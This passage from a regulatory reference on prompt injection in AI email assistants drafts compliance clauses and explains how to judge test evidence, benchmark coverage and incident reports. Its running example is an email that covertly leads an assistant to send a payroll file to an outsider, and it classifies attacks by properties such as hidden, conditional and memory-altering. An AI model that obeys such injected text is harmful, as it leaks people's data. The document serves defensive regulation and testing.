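|---|---|---|
| It comes from a trusted or untrusted source | Deployer | Deciding which senders and folders to trust, and keeping limits on trusted ones too |
| It adds an action or changes one | Deployer | Switching off unnecessary tools and requiring approval for the rest |
| It changes the assistant's memory | Deployer | Switching memory off, or reviewing what the assistant saves |
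| It is hidden from the reader | Deployer, using the provider's screens | Making sure staff see the recipient and full content before they approve a message |
| It imitates a system message or tool result | Provider of the assistant, with the model's provider | Marking outside text as data and training the model to respect the marks |
| It claims authority, invents a scenario or dictates the form of the answer | Provider of the model | Training the model to resist each construction and publishing the results |
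| It is encoded, or several inputs each supply a part | Both providers | Decoding text before checking it, and checking inputs together |

A deployer can't switch off an assistant's memory if the provider built no setting for it. The rule would then have to require the provider to add one or the deployer to choose another product. A small deployer has little power to negotiate with a large provider, so the duty to supply settings and test results should fall on the provider directly. Where the regulator has no authority over the provider, it can only require the deployer to obtain the settings and results by contract, and some deployers will fail to get them.

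A deployer can also remove a whole category from its duties. If the deployer switches off the assistant's memory and leaves no other lasting state, it can record "not possible" for attacks on memory instead of testing for them.

### Three versions of one clause

The drafts below are this reference's own illustrations, written for the firm's email assistant. The *bare clause* is the requirement from the start of this reference:

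> The deployer shall protect the assistant against prompt injection.

The *testing clause* adds a definition and a deadline:

> The deployer shall test the assistant for direct and indirect prompt injection, as defined in the 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, at least once every twelve months.

The *detailed clause* names properties of attacks and the evidence that the firm must keep:

> 1. In any session in which the assistant has read text from outside the firm, it shall not send data outside the firm, change a record or save anything to its memory unless a person has approved that action on a screen showing its full details. Sending data includes loading a link or an image. Software that does not rely on a language model shall enforce this limit.
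> 2. The deployer shall test the assistant before first use, every twelve months, and after any change to its model, tools, permissions, memory or connected sources. The tests shall include:
>    - attacks from users and attacks through every channel the assistant reads, including trusted ones
>    - attacks the user can see and attacks that are hidden
>    - attacks that take effect at once and attacks that wait for a condition
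>    - attacks that aim to change the assistant's memory, if it has one
>    - attacks that add an action and attacks that alter the content of an action or answer the user requested.
> 3. The provider shall supply the settings that paragraph 1 requires, test the model against each construction in the annex, and give the deployer the results for the current version.
> 4. The deployer shall keep a coverage statement listing the categories it tested, those it did not test, and why. The statement shall give the settings used, the number of attempts and successes in each category, and what the deployer changed as a result or why it changed nothing.

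Paragraph 1 applies whatever anyone intended, so it covers the supplier who innocently asked the reader to forward an invoice. The sentence about links and images is there because of EchoLeak, in which the data left through an image in Copilot's answer. The limit applies to the whole session because a firm might otherwise argue that the assistant had finished reading the newsletter before it sent the file.

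Suppose a careless deployer wants to comply as cheaply as possible:

| What the deployer does | Bare clause | Testing clause | Detailed clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs an email filter and runs no tests | Arguably complies | Breaks the clause | Breaks paragraph 2 |
| Tests the assistant with "send" switched off, then switches it on | Arguably complies | Complies until the next yearly test | Breaks paragraph 2 unless it tests again |
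| Tries one typed command and one visible email | Arguably complies | Complies | Breaks paragraph 2 |
| Finds that most attacks succeed and does nothing | Probably breaks the clause, if anyone finds out | Complies | Must have the limits in paragraph 1 and explain itself in writing |
| Tests each property once, with a feeble attack | Arguably complies | Complies | Complies on paper, though the coverage statement shows one attempt in each category |
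| Lets staff approve every message without reading it | Arguably complies | Complies | Complies on paper |

The bare clause has some use after a leak. A regulator could apply it much as the ICO applied the duty to take appropriate measures, and the firm couldn't defend itself by pointing to a completed test. But the clause gives the firm very little help before a leak.

The testing clause is in some ways worse, because it looks precise. A firm could run a single easy test each year, record a string of failures and still comply. Adding the bare clause would fix part of the problem, because the firm would then have a general duty to meet as well as a test to run.

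The detailed clause has two gaps. It doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, because a fair limit would need better statistical evidence than most firms have. And its main protection depends on people reading what they approve. Nearly every session of an email assistant involves outside mail, so staff could see dozens of approval requests a day and stop paying attention. The firm could reduce these requests by blocking some actions, such as sending anything from the payroll folder, and requiring approval for the rest.

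### Objections to category-based rules

Firms may treat a list of threats, such as ETSI's three examples, as the whole of their duty. The 2024 card standard guards against this with open-ended wording and a duty to deal with any flaw the company ranks as high-risk, but the company does its own ranking and can rank a problem low to avoid dealing with it. Paragraph 1 of the detailed clause offers better protection because it limits what the assistant may do after any attack, listed or not. Firms could still treat the tests in paragraph 2 as their whole duty, and a regulator should expect some to do the minimum.

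Lists also go out of date, and attackers change their wording faster than regulators can amend a rule, which is a good reason to keep particular tricks out of the main text. Whether an attack comes from an outsider, is hidden from the reader or changes the assistant's memory will probably matter for longer than whether it mentions a fictional role. A list of properties can go out of date too. Chang and colleagues expect that systems of several agents may need a further dimension for how an injection spreads between them. The detailed clause doesn't cover that, so the regulator would have to add it.

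False assurance is a more serious worry. Guess told its customers about its encrypted connections and firewall, but neither stopped an attacker from reading card numbers out of the database. A firm could advertise that it had "passed" a prompt-injection test without mentioning that the test left out memory. The coverage statement is meant to prevent this by listing what the firm didn't test. It will help an auditor or a large customer who reads it, but not the employee whose salary is in the payroll file. A regulator could also forbid firms to advertise compliance unless they publish the statement.

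The cost to small firms is harder to address, because testing an assistant through every channel after every change is not simple and cheap, as the FTC could say of the missing defences against SQL injection. A rule could partly address this by letting firms reduce their duties by reducing the risk. An assistant that can only summarise mail, with no memory and no way to load outside images, needs little testing beyond checks for misleading summaries. Providers could also test a standard configuration once and share the results with every customer who leaves the settings alone. A firm that wants an assistant with wide access to its files would still have to pay for testing, which seems fair, since the people whose information is in those files would bear much of the harm.

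Finally, whoever writes the list can benefit from it. When the card industry made an automated defence compulsory, it guaranteed customers for the companies that sell such tools, though this isn't evidence that they influenced the decision. A rule requiring "a prompt-injection filter" would give AI security vendors the same advantage, with less reason to think that the product works. Large providers might prefer a list that places the fault in deployers' settings, while deployers might prefer one that places it in the model. A regulator can limit this by writing the final text itself, publishing the comments it receives with the commenters' commercial interests, and specifying an outcome instead of a type of product where that is enough.

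## Judging a deployer's test evidence category by category

Suppose the firm sends its regulator a test report on the email assistant, with the headline "400 attacks, none successful". This could be accurate and still be poor evidence that the payroll file is safe. The regulator also needs to know what kinds of attack the tester tried, which settings the assistant had, what counted as success, and whether the assistant still did its job, since no attack would succeed against an assistant that ignored every request.

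Test results depend heavily on how the tester defines success. In *LLMail-Inject*, the competition whose attacks appeared in earlier comparisons, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) counted an attack as successful only if the simulated assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defences failed to detect it, and the assistant called its "send" tool with the right recipient and content. They also counted correct tool calls separately, whether or not a defence had detected the email. A tester who reports only complete successes could record zero because the assistant's search never retrieved the attack emails, so the model never faced an attack.

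### A coverage statement for the email assistant

The detailed clause drafted earlier requires a coverage statement of what the firm did and didn't test. Chang and colleagues provide three checklists that help in writing one. They address people who build benchmarks (standard collections of test attacks), defences and applications. Adapted to the email assistant, the main items are:

1. Describe the system: which sources its policy trusts, where a sender could hide text, what it keeps between sessions and which tools it can use.
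2. List the attack properties that could reach it, and rule out any it cannot support.
3. State where each defence acts, such as before the model reads an email or before a message leaves, and which properties it could affect.
4. Give the results for each property and for combinations of properties.
5. List what the tests left out, with reasons, and what the tester could not determine.
6. Name any property that could reach the system but that no available defence claims to cover.
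7. Write new test cases for the gaps, using the firm's own tasks and tools.

A regulator needs to know the number of attempts, which the checklists don't include. The statement below adds that number, using invented figures for the 400 attacks. Each attack has one value on each of the nine dimensions, so it counts once in every row.

| Dimension | Attempts with the more common value | Attempts with the less common value | Tester's explanation |
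|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted: 400 | Trusted: 0 | No access to an internal account |
| Number of inputs | One: 400 | Several: 0 | Test software sends one email at a time |
| Visibility | Visible: 300 | Hidden: 100 | |
| Readability | Direct: 360 | Needs decoding: 40 | |
| Condition | None: 360 | Conditional: 40 | |
| Assistant's memory | No change sought: 400 | Change sought: 0 | Memory switched off during tests |
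| Topic | Unrelated to the task: 320 | Related: 80 | |
| Intended effect | Changes actions: 380 | Changes content only: 20 | |
| User's task | Disrupted: 200 | Preserved: 200 | |

The tester never tried three of the nine less common values. The explanation for memory is the most worrying, because the firm's staff use the assistant with memory switched on. "Not possible" would be an acceptable entry only if the firm kept memory off in normal use. The missing test for trusted sources is easier to add, since the firm could lend the tester an internal account.

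The table also can't show whether any attack was both hidden and conditional. The firm tested 100 hidden attacks and 40 conditional ones, but the two groups may not overlap. The firm should therefore attach a list of the pairs of categories it tested.

A second table, which the model's provider would normally supply, should give results for the six construction classes. Without it, the regulator wouldn't know whether the 400 emails used different kinds of persuasion or one command with 400 different recipients.

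### What public benchmarks cover

Many testers begin with a public benchmark. Damianakis and Psounis labelled the attack texts in thirteen of them, along with a sample from the LLMail-Inject competition. The table shows four benchmarks that test agents, all thirteen benchmarks combined, and the LLMail-Inject sample. The last six columns give the percentage of texts in each class, and one text can belong to several classes.

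| Collection | Texts | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| All thirteen benchmarks | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
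| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

Damianakis and Psounis treat a class as covered if it appears in at least 5% of a collection's texts. By that rule, the four agent benchmarks each cover two to four of the six classes, and none contains any scenario framing. A small collection can meet the threshold with a single text, as AgentDyn does for obfuscation with one of its eleven texts.

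They recommend that every benchmark publish its row of this table and include several distinct texts for every class. A deployer could do the same for its own tests. If the deployer reports a good AgentDojo score, the regulator should ask what evidence the deployer has about the two classes missing from AgentDojo.

Chang and colleagues checked nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and LLMail-Inject, for combinations of properties. Nine dimensions form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, for a total of 144. Together, the benchmarks missed 19 of these, or 13%. Fifteen of the 19 were among the 36 combinations that join two less common values, such as an attack that is both hidden and conditional. A tester who ran all nine benchmarks would still miss 42% of those 36 combinations.

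Even the 125 covered combinations may have had little testing, because a combination counts as covered if a single benchmark contains one example of it. Some gaps are also easier to fill than others. Anyone can encode an existing attack to make it unreadable to a reviewer, but testing memory requires an assistant with memory.

A separate audit, *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and Bray, 2026), used different categories, a grid of four targets and six techniques built from 932 security studies. Three main benchmarks (HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo) covered at most 25% of the grid, and no two of them covered the same cell. No standard benchmark tested attacks that disrupt a service, although published attacks had made models produce 46 times as much text as normal. Such an attack on the firm could be an email that runs up a large bill without stealing anything. The researchers work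 for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, but they have released their data for others to check.

### What attackers do against live defences

LLMail-Inject tests what people try when they know about the defences. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get an email assistant to send an unauthorised message. Abdelnabi and colleagues told them how each defence worked and gave them feedback on every attempt, but didn't show them the assistant's answers, its system prompt or the exact name of the "send" tool. Participants could win money for successful attempts and faced no penalty for failed ones.

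Their attacks differed from those in curated benchmarks, as the table above shows. Structural spoofing, the imitation of a trusted source, appeared in 76% of their texts, compared with 35% of benchmark texts. Obfuscation appeared in 69%, compared with 5%, and social engineering in 67%, compared with 29%. After Damianakis and Psounis corrected for labelling errors, the three gaps were still 42, 59 and 32 percentage points. Scenario framing was less common in their texts, at 4% compared with 14%.

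Much of the gap in social engineering comes from one benchmark, ASB, which supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 curated texts and contains almost no social engineering. Without ASB, social engineering would make up about 52% of the curated texts rather than 29%, much closer to the competition's 67% (own arithmetic). Excluding ASB also gives about 32% for structural spoofing and 9% for obfuscation, so those gaps remain wide.

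These figures come from a single competition, and the sample overrepresents submissions that made the assistant call its tool. They also count attempts regardless of outcome, and only about 1.4% of LLMail-Inject's distinct submissions succeeded. Obfuscation may have been popular because several of the defences were text filters, and attackers facing an approval screen might choose other methods.

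There is stronger evidence that a good benchmark score can mislead. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had an attack success rate below 5% on older benchmarks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the competition, its rate was 32%, compared with 47% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 58% for GPT-4o. These models are no longer the newest, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's products, but a regulator can expect a similar gap wherever a defence has been tuned to familiar attacks.

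LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 different attack texts, but Chang and colleagues point out that it has only four scenarios, which fix the attacker's goal and intended effect. It would give the firm plenty of evidence about variations in an attack's wording, but almost none about attacks on memory.

### The 40-case experiment in full

The 40 rewritten attacks described earlier show how much a result can depend on the choice of cases. Chang and colleagues took all 40 user tasks from the office-work part of AgentDojo and paired each with one randomly chosen attack. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, then rewrote the attacks to add the three properties (conditional, on-topic and content-only). Chang and colleagues' labelling system accepted 35 rewrites at the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

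Chang and colleagues ran the original and rewritten cases on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. None of the original attacks succeeded, with or without a defence, and the undefended model completed all 40 user tasks. They had chosen Luna partly because it did so well on these cases, so the perfect score isn't an independent finding about the model.

Chang and colleagues also repeated the experiment once on two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini. The table shows those results alongside Luna's. Each cell gives the attack success rate on the rewritten cases, followed by the share of user tasks completed. A dash marks a value they plotted but did not state as a number.

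| Defence | GPT-5.6 Luna | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5%; – | 25%; 35% | 45%; 70% |
| CaMeL | 2.5%; 27.5% | 2.5%; 25% | 5%; 32.5% |
| MELON | 20%; – | 20%; 35% | –; – |
| DeBERTa detector | 7.5%; 40% | 12.5%; 22.5% | –; – |
| PromptArmor | 7.5%; 90% | 5%; 35% | 12.5%; 75% |

They also tested Meta SecAlign as a separate model. It had no failures on the original cases but a 17.5% attack success rate on the rewritten ones, the same rate as undefended Luna.

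The two older models also did worse on the rewritten cases. Without a defence, attack success rose from 5% to 25% on Llama and from 0% to 45% on GPT-4o mini. As with Luna, these increases don't isolate the effect of the three properties.

Completion figures also need a baseline. Llama completed only 35% of tasks with PromptArmor, but it completed the same share with no defence. The regulator should therefore ask for attack success and task completion, each with and without the defence.

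### How many tests are enough

Even if no attack in a test succeeds, the true success rate may be above zero. The *95% upper bound* is the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with the result. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. The calculations in the rest of this discussion are this reference's own.

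For the 40 original cases, solving (1 − *p*)^40 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 7.2% on the attack success rate. No successes in 40 tests is therefore compatible with one attack in fourteen succeeding. Bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 tests if no attack succeeds, or 473 if one does.

Small samples also make defences hard to compare. Seven successes in 40 are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 33%, and three in 40 with a rate of about 2% to 20%. These ranges overlap too much to show whether PromptArmor was better than no defence.

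The same formula gives a more modest reading of the firm's 400 attacks:

| Group of attacks | Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 0.7% |
| Hidden | 100 | 3.0% |
| Conditional | 40 | 7.2% |
| Content only | 20 | 13.9% |
| Seeking a change to memory | 0 | None |

The firm could truthfully advertise a bound below 1% for the mixture of attacks it tested. But if most real attacks on the assistant changed only the content of its answers, the relevant bound would be close to 14%.

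### Testing every pair of properties

Testing each of the 144 pairs separately, 299 times, would take 43,056 tests. A tester needs far fewer because each attack has a value on all nine dimensions and so covers 36 pairs at once. The layout below, a Plackett–Burman design, needs twelve tests per round. "Yes" means the attack has the less common value, and a blank means it has the more common one.

| Test | Trusted source | Several inputs | Hidden | Needs decoding | Conditional | Changes memory | On-topic | Content only | Task preserved |
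|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | |
| 2 | | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| 3 | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| 4 | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | | | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | | | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | | | | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | | Yes | | Yes |
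| 10 | | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | | Yes | |
| 11 | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | | Yes |
| 12 | | | | | | | | | |

In any two columns, each of the four combinations appears in exactly three tests. For example, the attack is both hidden and conditional in tests 2, 5 and 11. After 100 rounds, or 1,200 tests, the tester has tried each combination 300 times. If no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate for each combination is just under 1%.

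Each round needs new attack texts and user tasks. Chang and colleagues have written a useful starting set for an email assistant, with one example for each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine values. In their base case, an email asks the assistant to send a salary spreadsheet to an outsider. The examples describe what should happen rather than what happened in actual runs, so the firm would still have to test them on its own system.

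The bound applies to each pair separately. With 144 pairs, the chance is higher that at least one has a true rate above 1% and passes by luck. Keeping that overall chance below 5% would take 265 rounds, or 3,180 tests. Combinations of three properties also get less testing. Some appear only once per round, so 100 successful rounds leave a bound of about 3% for them. This matters in practice because the rewritten attacks in the 40-case experiment combined three properties.

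### Why the real risk may be higher

Some combinations may be impossible on a particular system. If the firm switches memory off permanently, the tester can drop that column and the rest of the design stays balanced. The design is harder to adjust when two values are possible separately but not together. Suppose the only trusted source is an internal chat that shows staff everything the assistant reads. A trusted message can't be hidden, so tests 3, 9 and 11 can't run. Only test 1 would still combine a trusted source with text that needs decoding, and the bound for that pair after 100 rounds would rise to about 3%. The tester should add more tests for the affected pairs and record that trusted messages can't be hidden, instead of replacing hidden messages with visible ones without saying so.

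Tests may also depend on one another. Suppose a tester writes 30 attack emails and rewords each ten times. If all ten versions of an email always succeed or fail together, the 300 tests provide only as much evidence as 30, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Sending one email 300 times is worse, because it measures only how much the assistant's response to that email varies. The 7.2% bound for Chang and colleagues' original cases is also a little too low, because the 40 cases drew on only 14 attack goals. A report should give the number of distinct texts, user tasks and attack goals as well as the number of attempts.

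Adaptive attackers weaken the bound most, because the calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, while an attacker can study a failure and try something else. Even an attacker who learns nothing and has a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A report should therefore distinguish the success rate per attempt from the share of targets that an attacker eventually beat. In preliminary work, Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to refine AgentDojo attacks against recent models. They report that the refined attacks eventually succeeded on a high share of tasks, but do not yet give a figure.

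No sample size solves this problem, but the firm can add a separate test with adaptive attackers. LLMail-Inject offers a workable format, where testers know the defences, get feedback and may try again. The report should state how long the testers had, what they knew and how many attempts they needed for their first success. For the payroll file, the firm should also assume that an attack will eventually work and test whether ordinary software still blocks the message, since that test doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's next wording.

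### What certification can add

A regulator that supervises thousands of firms can't read every test log, so it may want to rely on certificates from independent assessors. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, sets requirements for AI systems and matches some of them to prompt injection. These include threat modelling, an inventory of the AI systems in use and security evaluations such as red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. HITRUST also groups requirements by function, such as preventing, detecting or correcting a problem.

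This would help the regulator find firms that have done nothing. A firm without a list of its AI systems is unlikely to have tested them all. But evidence that a red-team exercise took place doesn't show whether the exercise included attacks on memory, or how many.

HITRUST describes prompt injection as an adversary crafting malicious "user prompts", which suggests direct injection, though its references include NIST's sections on both direct and indirect injection. An assessor who relied on the description alone could approve a test that left out indirect injection, such as malicious instructions in an email sent to the assistant.

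A certificate tied to categories would be more useful. It would need to name the edition of the classification and the assistant's version and settings, and have the coverage statement attached. It should lapse after any change that would require new tests under the detailed clause. The assessor should choose at least some of the attacks, because a firm that chooses them all can pass by picking easy ones.

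A single pass mark for attack success would be a mistake, because a 1% rate might be tolerable for an attack that inserts an advertisement into a summary but unacceptable for one that sends out payroll data. For the payroll attack, the assessor should check that a limit outside the model works every time. Certifying deployers this way would cost more than reviewing documents, which is a reason for providers to share tests of standard configurations.

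### Signs of a weak report

A regulator can notice many problems without repeating any tests:

- *The report gives one total.* The firm should be able to break it down by category, including those with no attempts.
- *It names a benchmark but not its contents.* A good AgentDojo score is no evidence about scenario framing or output coercion.
- *The tested settings differ from those in use.* This includes memory, tools, permissions and the version of the model.
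- *It omits completed tasks.* A defence may have blocked attacks by blocking ordinary work.
- *All the attacks are old and public.* Developers may have tuned the defence to them.
- *Nothing is marked "unknown" or "not possible".* AgentDojo doesn't specify which sources are trusted, so a complete table based only on that benchmark must contain guesses.
- *The tester changed the definition of success after seeing the results.* The test plan should have a date earlier than the first attempt.
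- *There is no comparison without the defence.* On the 40 original cases, every defence stopped every attack, but so did the model with no defence, so the result gave no reason to buy any of them.

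## Reporting incidents in shared terms and revising the categories

Even a thorough test covers only the attacks the tester thought of. Regulators learn about other attacks from incident reports, but they can count incidents across firms only if the firms describe the same attack in the same way.

### What an incident report must record

The minimum record proposed earlier describes a single attack, but reports need a few more entries if someone is going to count them together. The table is this reference's own proposal and uses the payroll attack again as its example.

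| Entry | For the payroll attack | What goes wrong in the totals without it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry route | Email from outside the firm, hidden from the reader | Attacks by employees and by strangers end up in one figure |
| Authorised task | Summarise unread mail | Nobody can separate attacks from things the user asked for |
| Category and edition | NISTAML.015, 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 | A change of definition looks like a change in the number of attacks |
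| Effect | Assistant sent the file to an outside address | A blocked attempt counts the same as a theft |
| Persistence | None found after a check of the memory | One planted rule that acts in five sessions may count as five attacks |
| How the firm found the attack | An employee noticed the message in the "sent" folder | Firms that look harder seem to suffer more attacks |
| Related reports | The same newsletter went to other customers of the supplier | One mailing looks like a dozen unrelated attacks |

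A firm that reviews its logs every week will find failed attempts that another firm never notices. If both record how they found each attack, a regulator can compare them fairly, for example by counting only the incidents that employees noticed. The report should also give the dates when the injected text arrived, took effect and was found, since these can be months apart in an attack on the assistant's memory.

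The regulator also has to decide what counts as one incident. If the newsletter reaches 40 mailboxes at one firm, the regulator could count one incident or 40. A simple rule would be to count one incident per organisation for each injected text, and to record the number of mailboxes and people affected separately.

### What existing reporting schemes count

Several reporting schemes could receive some version of the payroll attack. They start from different events, so their totals don't measure the same thing.

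| Scheme | What leads to a report | Use for counting prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Low, because the harm decides what counts and most injections fall below the threshold |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | A major computer incident at a financial firm, judged by factors such as customers affected, duration, data lost and cost | Better, because the final report follows an analysis of the root cause |
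| GDPR breach notice | A breach of personal data that is likely to put people at risk | Covers the payroll attack, but groups it with lost laptops and misdirected letters |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Someone actively exploits a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | Depends on whether the provider accepts that its product has a flaw |
| OECD common reporting framework | An organisation chooses to use it for an AI incident | Describes the system and the harm in terms that several countries can share |
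| MITRE's AI incident sharing | An organisation volunteers an account of an attack | Closest to the attack method, but volunteers are not a representative sample |
| CVE record | Someone identifies a vulnerability in a particular product | Can name CWE-1427, but counts flaws, not attacks |

The firm would most likely report the payroll attack through a GDPR notice. It would have to describe the breach, the people and records affected, the likely consequences and its response. It could meet these requirements truthfully by writing that "an employee's email account sent a payroll file to the wrong address", and the data-protection authority would not know that a language model was involved.

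The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty, which started on 11 September 2026, is the newest of these. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes the duty as aimed at something other than excessive agency, which had just risen in OWASP's ranking. The duty falls on the manufacturer. If the firm reported the payroll attack to the assistant's provider, the provider might reply that the product worked as designed and that the firm had given it too many permissions, in which case neither would report an exploited flaw.

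None of the legal triggers in the table depends on what the user asked the system to do. A regulator could fix much of this by adding two questions to an existing form: whether text from a user or outsider changed what an AI system did, and which classification and edition the firm used to label the incident. That would cost firms less than a separate scheme for reporting prompt injection.

### What OWASP found in 6,639 incidents

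OWASP tried to combine records from different sources for the 2026 edition of its Top 10. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. The project's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that the team gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort, which left out 1,075, or 14% (own arithmetic).

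The vote made up 75% of the final ranking and the incident data 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project's leaders as saying that one noisy year of data should not overturn "the judgment of the people doing the work". They still gave the data enough weight to move a risk up or down when it differed sharply from the vote.

Sensitive information disclosure ranked high in both the vote and the incident record, and it stayed second. Both also supported moving excessive agency from sixth to third. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, and it moved from ninth to seventh. Prompt injection stayed first, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone.

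A weighted average of the two rankings would not easily produce that result. If prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh in the data, its average rank would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, behind any risk that came second in both. Sensitive information disclosure may have been such a risk, since Invicti calls it the one entry on which the vote and the data fully agree. OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks, in which case a very large lead in the vote could make up for few incidents, or its leaders may have used their own judgement. A regulator that borrowed the method should publish the formula and both sets of figures, because the choice of formula can change which risk comes first.

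### Why the count for prompt injection was low

OWASP's leaders attribute the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The two claims could both be true if limits on permissions prevent damage after the model fails. But the defense effect is hard to disprove, because a high count would have been an equally good reason to rank prompt injection first.

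A second possibility is that incidents are under-reported. A firm that has lost its payroll file has good reasons not to say so publicly. Vulnerability databases record flaws in products, so they would not normally include a leak caused by the firm's own settings. Published security advisories have no standard field for whether a language model was involved, so relevant cases are easy to miss.

OWASP's own diagram suggests a third. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes it as a target with three rings:

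- The outer ring holds the ways in: prompt injection, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning.
- The middle ring holds the risks that make an attack worse: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling.
- The centre holds the results: sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

If public records describe what went wrong more often than how it started, some cases that began in the outer ring will be counted under the risks in the centre. Two of the three results did rank high in the incident data. This can't be the whole explanation, since excessive agency also ranked high and is not in the centre.

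Finally, practitioners may overrate prompt injection. Many contributors to OWASP's work sell protection against it. In its announcement of the new edition, OWASP (2026) names WitnessAI among its new sponsors and quotes supportive statements from Palo Alto Networks and PromptArmor. All three companies sell AI security. That doesn't show that the vote was biased, and hundreds of experts contributed. There is also some evidence that attackers are becoming more active. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google measurement showing that malicious injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. However, many of these injections may never reach an assistant that could do any damage.

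These explanations lead to different predictions, so better data could help to separate them:

| Explanation | What an investigator should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Defences work | Many blocked attempts, and more successful ones at firms with weak defences |
| Firms under-report | Successful injections in firms' logs that they never made public |
| Records describe consequences | More injections when someone rereads the same 6,639 records for their causes |
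| Practitioners overrate the risk | Few attempts, and little damage even at firms with weak defences |

Rereading the records would take the least work of these checks, because OWASP has already collected them, but it would work only for records that include how the incident began. The other checks need private logs, which a regulator could obtain more easily than OWASP could.

### Ten reports filed in two ways

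The ten reports below are invented, and each gets one label for its cause and one for its consequence. The first four describe incidents that began with a prompt injection.

| Report | Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A newsletter makes an assistant send out the payroll file | Prompt injection | Disclosure |
| 2. An email makes an assistant report false bank details for a supplier | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
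| 3. Hidden text in a CV makes a screening tool exaggerate the applicant's experience | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
| 4. A web page makes an agent repeat a costly search thousands of times | Prompt injection | Unbounded consumption |
| 5. A chatbot invents a refund policy | Model error | Misinformation |
| 6. An assistant misreads the total on an invoice | Model error | Misinformation |
| 7. An assistant cites a regulation that doesn't exist | Model error | Misinformation |
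| 8. A tampered add-on copies emails to its author | Supply chain | Disclosure |
| 9. An assistant with access to too many folders shows an employee other people's salaries | Excessive permissions | Disclosure |
| 10. An agent gets stuck in a loop and uses up its monthly budget | Missing spending limit | Unbounded consumption |

When the incidents are classified by cause, prompt injection ranks first with four reports, followed by model error with three and the other causes with one each. Classifying the same incidents by consequence puts misinformation first with five reports, followed by disclosure with three and unbounded consumption with two, and prompt injection no longer appears in the ranking.

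The ranking by cause also depends on whether someone goes back to the email and the CV, because without them reports 2 and 3 look like ordinary model errors. If nobody checks, the count for model error rises to five and the count for prompt injection falls to two. A regulator should therefore expect to undercount injections that change only the content of an answer more than those that send a file, because sending a file leaves a message in the "sent" folder.

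Firms have good reasons to file incidents by consequence. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that an attacker and an agent caught in a loop can both exhaust a budget. The same spending limit would contain the damage in reports 4 and 10. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a guide on the Taiwanese site iThome, points out that defenders using OWASP's diagram work outwards from the centre, deciding first which results they can't accept and then what each ring has to block. But a firm that files only by consequence won't find out that four of its ten incidents came from text its systems should not have obeyed.

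Recording both labels solves most of this. Death certificates work similarly. The doctor writes down the chain of events, and statisticians use fixed rules to select the underlying cause for the main tables without discarding the rest. For the payroll attack, the chain would be prompt injection, then excessive agency, then disclosure. The regulator could count each stage separately, as long as it didn't report them as three incidents.

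According to the iThome guide, the diagram gives the middle risks dotted outlines because they can belong to more than one ring. Excessive agency, for instance, can be where an attack begins if someone has compromised a tool that the agent calls. A safer rule is therefore to label each event's position in a particular incident than to give every category a permanent position.

### When to add or merge a category

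Incident reports will eventually include attacks that fit none of the categories. Damianakis and Psounis's four tests for a new construction class, described earlier, keep the list of classes short. A candidate that uses an existing mechanism or fits within an existing class counts as a technique, or a more specific form of one, rather than a new class.

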